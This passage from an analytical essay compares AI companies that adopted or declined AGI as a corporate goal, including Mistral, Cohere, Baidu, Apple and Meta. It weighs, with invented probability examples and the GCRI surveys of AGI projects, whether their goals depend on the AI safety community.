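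Frosst's technical reason now looks weaker than his commercial one, because the leading models have improved a great deal since he gave it, partly through the reinforcement learning that Yang Zhilin was recommending at the time. Cohere has not changed its position, and in April 2026 Frosst was still explaining why it put practical and secure products ahead of AGI, according to AI Applied's *Cohere Co-Founder Nick Frosst on Enterprise AI and Sovereignty* (2026).

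### Baidu and Apple

Baidu had more early contact with these ideas than most of the Chinese adopters. Dario Amodei worked at its Silicon Valley laboratory in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 Joel Hestness and other Baidu researchers published one of the first large studies of how predictably models improve with more data. Baidu also responded quickly to ChatGPT, presenting its chatbot Ernie in March 2023. But in May 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, told the VivaTech conference in Paris that AGI was more than ten years away. That July in Shanghai he urged the industry to stop competing over models and build applications, because he thought models were worthless without them.

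Li had defended closed models for years, but under pressure from competitors, Baidu released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025, a few months after DeepSeek became famous. He did not adopt DeepSeek's goal of AGI, and in November 2025 he was still arguing that applications should capture most of AI's value. He is not known to have declared AGI a goal in 2026, although his ten-year forecast for AGI is now old and he may have shortened it.

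Apple has said much less about AGI. In June 2024 it presented its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, as help with writing, photographs and notifications. It gave no public reason for leaving AGI out, so its position has to be inferred from its deals with other companies. Apple let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it announced with Google that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini. A company determined to build AGI would be unlikely to depend on a competitor for its main model. Apple's silence is weaker evidence about its private research, because it rarely discusses any project before it has a product to sell.

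### Four comparisons

Each of these companies resembles one of the adopters closely enough to make a useful comparison.

| Adopter and non-adopter | Cash | Cloud business | Leader's earlier belief in AGI | AGI as a way to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and Mistral | Mistral raised more in 2023 | Neither at first; Mistral from 2025 | Yang had bet on scaling since 2017; Mensch rejected AGI | Little sign at Moonshot; Mistral offered openness |
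| Zhipu and Cohere | Both relied on investors | Neither | Zhipu claims it from 2019; Cohere's founders showed none | Little sign at either |
| Alibaba and Baidu | Ample at both, with more at Alibaba | Both | Unknown for Wu; Li expected a long wait | Little sign at either |
| Meta and Apple | Ample at both | Neither had a large one | Little sign at either | Openly at Meta; little sign at Apple |

Money limits what a company can do to pursue AGI more than whether it declares AGI a goal. The firms that adopted the goal did not consistently have more money than those that declined it. Apple generated about $100 billion in free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, enough to pay for a frontier laboratory many times over, but spent only about $13 billion on capital projects, less than a fifth of what Meta spent. Among the start-ups, Mistral closed two rounds in 2023 worth €490 million in total,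 nearly twice what Moonshot raised that year. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had far less money than he thought AGI would cost, but he adopted the goal anyway.

Having a cloud business doesn't distinguish the firms that adopted the goal from those that declined it either. Alibaba and Baidu both have one, but only Alibaba presented superintelligence as its goal. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta adopted the goal without a large cloud business.

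Mistral's history is still some evidence that having a cloud business matters. The company announced its own cloud platform in June 2025 and has since committed €4 billion to data centres in France and Sweden. "The growth of the cloud is artificial intelligence," Mensch told French lawmakers in May 2026, according to French Tech Journal. Lample made his prediction about superintelligence the same month. In July Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure, and in September Mistral raised €3 billion, part of it for frontier research. Mistral's founders stayed the same, so this is in some ways a better test than comparing two companies. But Mistral's money, its cloud business and Europe's distrust of the United States all grew over the same period, and any of them could have changed the company's tone.

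The need to recruit researchers explains less about why firms adopted AGI goals than Zuckerberg's remarks about ambitious researchers suggest. Mistral hired some of the researchers Meta most needed, even though its CEO, Mensch, said he didn't believe in AGI. TIME's *Mistral AI's CEO on Microsoft and Europe’s AI Ecosystem* cites a Mistral executive's claim that more than half of the team that developed Llama was working for Mistral by early 2024. Asked about this, Mensch said that the company first hired friends and then attracted others with its mission of making the field more open. He estimated that it had found about 15 people who knew how to train such models, perhaps a tenth of the world's total.

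That was a small team in a small field, and a goal may matter more when a company needs hundreds of people. Apple lost Ruoming Pang, who led its work on foundation models, to Meta's superintelligence division in July 2025. Meta offered both enormous pay and an ambitious goal, so his departure doesn't show which attracted him.

The adopters differ most clearly from the non-adopters in whether a leader already expected very capable machines. Yang and Son did well before ChatGPT, and Suleyman brought a similar expectation to Microsoft. Liang may have held one by 2021. None of the four non-adopters is known to have had a leader with such a belief. Moonshot and Mistral are an especially useful comparison because their founders differed mainly in what they already believed. Young researchers who had worked for large American technology companies started both firms within about a month of each other,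 in response to the same event.

This result has limits. Belief was not necessary, since Zuckerberg and Amazon's Andy Jassy showed little sign of it before their companies adopted the name or the goal. Belief is also hard to measure independently. Adopters such as Zhipu have reason to claim a long-standing belief, while a founder who sells office software has no reason to mention an early interest in thinking machines. Only evidence from before adoption, such as Yang's early papers and Son's 2010 presentation, avoids this problem.

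### Who benefits from believing in AGI

Companies that can't afford to train frontier models have reason to disparage AGI. A smaller, cheap model that runs on customers' own computers looks like the sensible choice if they think AGI is a distraction, but if they think only the most intelligent model matters, they will buy from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the year before Mensch's spring 2024 interview with TIME, his company, Mistral, had spent a little over €25 million, while executives at several competitors expected to spend $100 billion on computing. He could hardly have told investors that the company with the most computing power would win.

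Mensch made the same accusation in reverse in October 2026, when he said some companies have spent so much on their models that they have an interest in limiting competition, and therefore in claiming AI is too dangerous for anyone else to deploy. A company that sells computing power has a similar interest in praising AGI, because customers who expect AGI will reserve more capacity. Both accusations are plausible, so neither group's statements can be taken at face value.

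Statements that go against a speaker's interest are more informative. Li played down AGI and Nadella was dismissive of AGI milestones, although Baidu and Microsoft both rent out computing power. Liang committed DeepSeek to AGI when he had too few chips to compete on equal terms. Li's and Nadella's statements may still have served their interests. Nadella had the OpenAI contract to consider, and Li may have preferred applications because Baidu already had search, maps and self-driving taxis to put them in.

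Another test is whether firms become more enthusiastic about AGI as they get richer, as they should if they disparaged it because they lacked money. Mistral did, at least in part. Cohere had not by April 2026, although Sacra's *Cohere* puts its 2026 valuation at $20.5 billion, close to Mistral's. But Cohere, with estimated recurring revenue of $240 million in 2025, was still far too small to pay for frontier training, so it could have held its position out of either conviction or lack of money.

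The problem also affects which group a firm is placed in. A start-up that wanted to build AGI but failed to raise the money might describe itself as an enterprise software company, and it would then be counted as having declined the goal. Apple and Baidu could have afforded a serious attempt, so they are more useful for the comparison than Mistral and Cohere.

### What so few firms can establish

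The four counterexamples show that competition with OpenAI does not always lead a company to adopt OpenAI's goal, though one would be enough if it faced real competition. Cohere is the strongest case because it sells the same kind of product as OpenAI to some of the same customers and declined the goal for years.

The pressure varied among the other firms. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the pressure on Baidu came mainly from Chinese competitors and investors' expectations. Apple earned its money from devices on which people could use ChatGPT, and OpenAI was its partner for a time. Meta had more reason to worry because chatbots compete with Instagram for people's time. Rivalry may still explain the pattern if the firms under the most pressure adopted the goal and Apple was never under much. But this account would also have to explain why Cohere declined the goal and why Mistral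 waited three years to adopt it.

The comparison can't show how likely a company is to adopt the goal, because it includes only firms well known for wanting AGI or for not wanting it. It leaves out hundreds of companies that built language models without saying anything memorable about AGI. It also can't separate causes that arrived together, as Mistral's did. With eight adopters and four non-adopters, one more reversal could change the pattern. If Li announced next year that Baidu was building superintelligence, Baidu and Alibaba would look like two cloud companies that adopted the same goal at different times, and having a cloud business would seem a much more important explanation than it does now.

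## Whether rivalry with OpenAI makes the goal independent of the safety community

Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the safety community's warnings in 2017 and made AGI Meta's goal only after ChatGPT had succeeded. Even if Meta adopted the goal because of competition, it may owe that goal indirectly to the safety community. OpenAI's founders took their purpose partly from that community, and without it there might have been no ChatGPT for Meta to respond to.

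A firm's AGI goal can therefore depend on the safety community even if the firm had no direct exposure to it. It may not, because without OpenAI another company might have shown that the technology worked, or the firm might have wanted AGI anyway.

### From the warnings to a rival's boardroom

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others first persuaded some technologists that AGI was possible and would matter enormously, and helped a few of them find money and colleagues. Some of these technologists founded OpenAI, which trained GPT-3 and released ChatGPT. Executives at other companies saw the result, worried about falling behind and announced the same goal. They could have done so without sharing any of the safety community's fear of catastrophe.

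Meta's goal might not depend on the safety community's early warnings, even if OpenAI would not have existed without that community and Zuckerberg was responding to OpenAI. If, without OpenAI, Google would have released a popular chatbot a few months later, Zuckerberg would have responded to Google, and Meta would have ended up with much the same goal.

Suppose a company, Firm X, has had no contact with the safety community. The community can influence it only by helping to create a laboratory whose success Firm X notices. In this invented example, the chance of such a success by 2023 is 90% with the community and 20% without it. Firm X has an 80% chance of adopting AGI as its goal by 2025 if the success happens, and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

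With the safety community, Firm X's overall chance of adopting the goal is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. Without it, the chance is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. The community has raised the probability by 49 percentage points, although nobody at Firm X has read anything it wrote.

Multiplying two differences gives the same answer. The community raised the chance of a visible success by 70 percentage points, and a visible success raised Firm X's chance of adopting the goal by 70 points, so the community raised Firm X's chance of adopting the goal by 49 points (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Firm X's adoption of the goal depends heavily on the community only if both differences are large, and an alternative route to the goal can shrink either one.

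| Invented case | Chance of a visible success without the community | Chance that Firm X adopts the goal without a visible success | Overall chance with the community | Overall chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good alternative route | 20% | 10% | 73% | 24% | 49 points |
| Another company would probably have succeeded | 70% | 10% | 73% | 59% | 14 points |
| Firm X's founder already wanted AGI | 20% | 60% | 78% | 64% | 14 points |
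| Both alternatives | 70% | 60% | 78% | 74% | 4 points |

SoftBank is closest to the third case, because by 2010 Masayoshi Son was predicting machines smarter than people. Meta is closer to one of the first two, since before ChatGPT Zuckerberg showed little sign of wanting AGI. Which of those two fits better depends on how likely another company was to do what OpenAI did.

If Firm X would have adopted the goal by the 2035 deadline anyway, the safety community only brought the decision forward. The goal then depends counterfactually on the community only if Firm X would otherwise have adopted it "much later", and a delay of a few months would not qualify.

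### What OpenAI might have lacked

In 2026, the blogger henryaj argued in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that effective altruists who feared AI had supplied some of the advances needed to build it. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, whom henryaj describes as early effective altruists, helped invent it as a way to make AI do what people intend. It also turned models that only continued text into helpful assistants, which made ChatGPT so popular.

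In its other main example, scaling, the essay gives a small group of effective altruists too much credit for realising early that language models would improve predictably with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. Researchers at Baidu published a large study of predictable improvement in 2017, and Yang Zhilin learned to rely on scale at Google.

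The essay has better evidence that Amodei influenced how OpenAI used this knowledge, quoting Karen Hao's account of the decision to build GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei insisted because he saw scaling language models as the fastest path to AGI, and other leaders supported him. Leaders with less conviction might have divided the same chips among a dozen projects.

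GPT-3 impressed Liang Wenfeng before High-Flyer made its largest chip purchase, so Amodei's decision may also have influenced DeepSeek, even though Liang has no known contact with the safety community. But henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

While AGI was still a fringe goal, the safety community made up a small part of the field but a much larger part of the people who took AGI seriously. It helped some of those people start laboratories, which probably advanced AI's capabilities more than any of its research methods did. An estimate of its influence based only on its papers would leave this out.

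This influence should have weakened over time. Once AGI was commonly discussed at AI companies, researchers could learn about it and find colleagues who shared the ambition to build it without going through the safety community. But many people who now talk about AGI may be following fashion, and would not have bet on it as Amodei did when others doubted it.

A bolder claim is that Nadella, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took AGI seriously only because OpenAI forced them to. This fits Zuckerberg fairly well, since he had known about the technology for a decade through his own laboratory, but it fits Nadella less well because he invested in OpenAI partly to catch up with Google.

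Pichai is a poor example of OpenAI's influence, because Google was funding DeepMind's AGI research long before ChatGPT. But DeepMind's founders had their own ties to the safety community, so Google's goal could still depend on that community through DeepMind.

For the same reason, imagining a world without OpenAI is a poor test of the community's influence. henryaj points out that Anthropic had released Claude as a private research preview before ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI had failed in 2022, Anthropic might have had the visible success instead. Without the safety community, probably neither company would have existed.

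### Thinking machines without Yudkowsky or Bostrom

The main argument that the goal didn't depend on the safety community is that thinking machines were already a familiar idea. Philosophy students learned about the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Many science fiction stories featured robots that took over the world, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would match people. Engineers who saw neural networks improve would have thought of building more general machines even if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written anything.

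On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions mattered less than they seem to. Many founders and investors were looking for each other, so other people would have met and started similar companies a little later. One informal guess is that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them, AI would have been perhaps 6 to 12 months behind by 2025, with different companies in the lead and less attention to safety.

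That guess has some support in the history of the technology, though it isn't based on a model or data. Google researchers invented the transformer, and Google was training large language models before GPT-3. If the delay were a year, Zuckerberg might have declared AGI his goal in January 2025 instead of January 2024, and it would be misleading to say Meta's goal depended on the safety community.

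However, the technology could have arrived later without the goal. Cohere and Mistral sold language models for years without pursuing AGI. In a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese technology companies might have sold language models as another cloud service, for writing emails and answering customers. Their executives would have had little reason to call the models a step towards general intelligence, or to spend huge sums finding out how capable they could become.

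Such companies would probably have discovered scaling eventually, because larger models would have made them more money. Chips would have been better by then, so progress could have been very fast, and hardly anyone would have worked on safety in the meantime. This story is plausible but isn't evidence. It does show how the safety community might have greatly affected whether companies aimed for AGI while barely changing when powerful models arrived.

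The story depends on the assumption that founders' beliefs shape what their firms build. Amodei's insistence on GPT-3 supports this, as does the contrast between Moonshot and Mistral. A technology can also work and still not attract investment. Interest in solar power faded in the 1980s although the technology worked, and language models could have gone unfunded until someone believed in them.

Using this assumption to argue for dependence has two problems. Yang expected very capable machines but is not known to have feared them, so a founder could hold the belief that mattered without sharing the safety community's main concern. Commercial demand might also have led firms to the goal. Zuckerberg, for example, argued that Meta's products needed general intelligence.

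### The AGI projects that already existed

Two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research organisation that studies threats to humanity, help to show how common the goal was before ChatGPT. Seth Baum carried out the first, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, in 2017. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) updated it in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, collecting most of their data between June and September 2020, around the time GPT-3 appeared.

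The researchers looked for projects in earlier surveys, in an AGI journal and conference series, and on the internet. In 2020 they added GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a directory of companies. They then read what each project had published and classified the project by features such as institution, size, stated goals and engagement with safety. They counted a project as active if it had published anything, even a website update, in the previous three years.

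In 2017 Baum found 45 projects. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72, but their wider search included 25 projects that Baum had missed, so the actual number grew only from 70 to 72.

| | Found by Baum in 2017 | Active in 2017, after the wider search | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Based at least partly in companies | 17 | 38 | 45 |
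| Stated a goal of benefiting humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Stated a goal of advancing knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Stated a goal of making a profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Acknowledged safety issues but did no dedicated work on them | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissed safety concerns | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No identifiable position on safety | 26 | 39 | 38 |

A project could state more than one goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues took these statements at face value, which is why only three projects are counted as seeking profit, although 45 were in companies. The figures are better evidence of how projects presented themselves than of why their founders started them.

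More than half of the projects had no identifiable position on safety. This suggests that people could pursue AGI without much interest in its dangers, although some may have worked on safety without saying so. Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense, began in 1984, long before the safety community existed. Other founders knew the arguments and rejected them, including the founder of Omega, a small Turkish project, who called the risk "comical".

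Even the 18 projects that were active on safety did not necessarily have ties to the safety community. Cyc counted as active partly because a company that sold its technology promised to show users the reasoning behind each conclusion, which has little to do with preventing a superintelligence from taking over.

By 2020 AGI was also becoming a fashionable label. The researchers listed another 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI or something related but showed little or no sign of working on it. They suggested that some were using the term to attract attention. If so, the label had some commercial value more than two years before ChatGPT.

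### Would the large firms have followed?

The surveys show that people in dozens of countries were pursuing AGI before 2020, many with no visible interest in safety. But most had very little money. Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 53 had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. A small laboratory can pursue AGI because its founder finds the idea exciting, while the head of a large company has to justify spending billions of dollars on it. The small projects therefore show that the idea was available, but not that Meta or Alibaba would have paid to pursue it.

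The researchers' findings about the large companies are more informative. They counted Microsoft's main AI research group as an AGI project because it hoped to develop "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence", though much of its work had other aims. In 2017, Microsoft had also bought Maluuba, a Canadian company whose stated vision was to solve AGI. Facebook's CommAI project aimed to build general-purpose agents. Baidu claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI, and Tencent said in 2019 that a program that had beaten leading players of a video game would help it reach AGI.

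Research groups inside large companies were pursuing AGI well before ChatGPT, which is some evidence that these firms could have adopted the goal without OpenAI's success. But none of these projects made AGI the goal of the whole company, and without a visible success, AGI research was easy to neglect or abandon. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that by 2020 AGI no longer seemed to be a major theme at Baidu. Uber, which also had an AGI project, closed its AI laboratory that year while cutting 3,000 jobs.

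The researchers also searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon and Apple and found none. They could have missed secret projects, and they could have missed Chinese ones because they searched only in English. Amazon and Alibaba later adopted the name or the goal, while Baidu, which had once claimed to be working on AGI, did not. Having an early project was therefore a poor predictor of which large firms would adopt the goal. OpenAI's success, and later DeepSeek's, probably mattered more.

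This is evidence for one half of the dependence argument, that a visible success made large firms much more likely to adopt the goal. The other half is that nobody else would have produced such a success for a long time. Only four projects in the 2020 survey were large. Two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic attempts to simulate brains. The others were OpenAI and DeepMind, which both had founders from the AI-risk community. None of the smaller projects looked ready to replace OpenAI or DeepMind.

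But the surveys left out Google Brain, the most likely replacement for OpenAI. They excluded most groups working on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI, and Fitzgerald and colleagues judged that Google Brain was focused on narrower AI. Google Brain had the chips, the money and many of the people who had invented the transformer. How long Meta and the others would have waited without OpenAI depends largely on when Google would have released a chatbot as good as ChatGPT, which can't be determined from a count of AGI projects.
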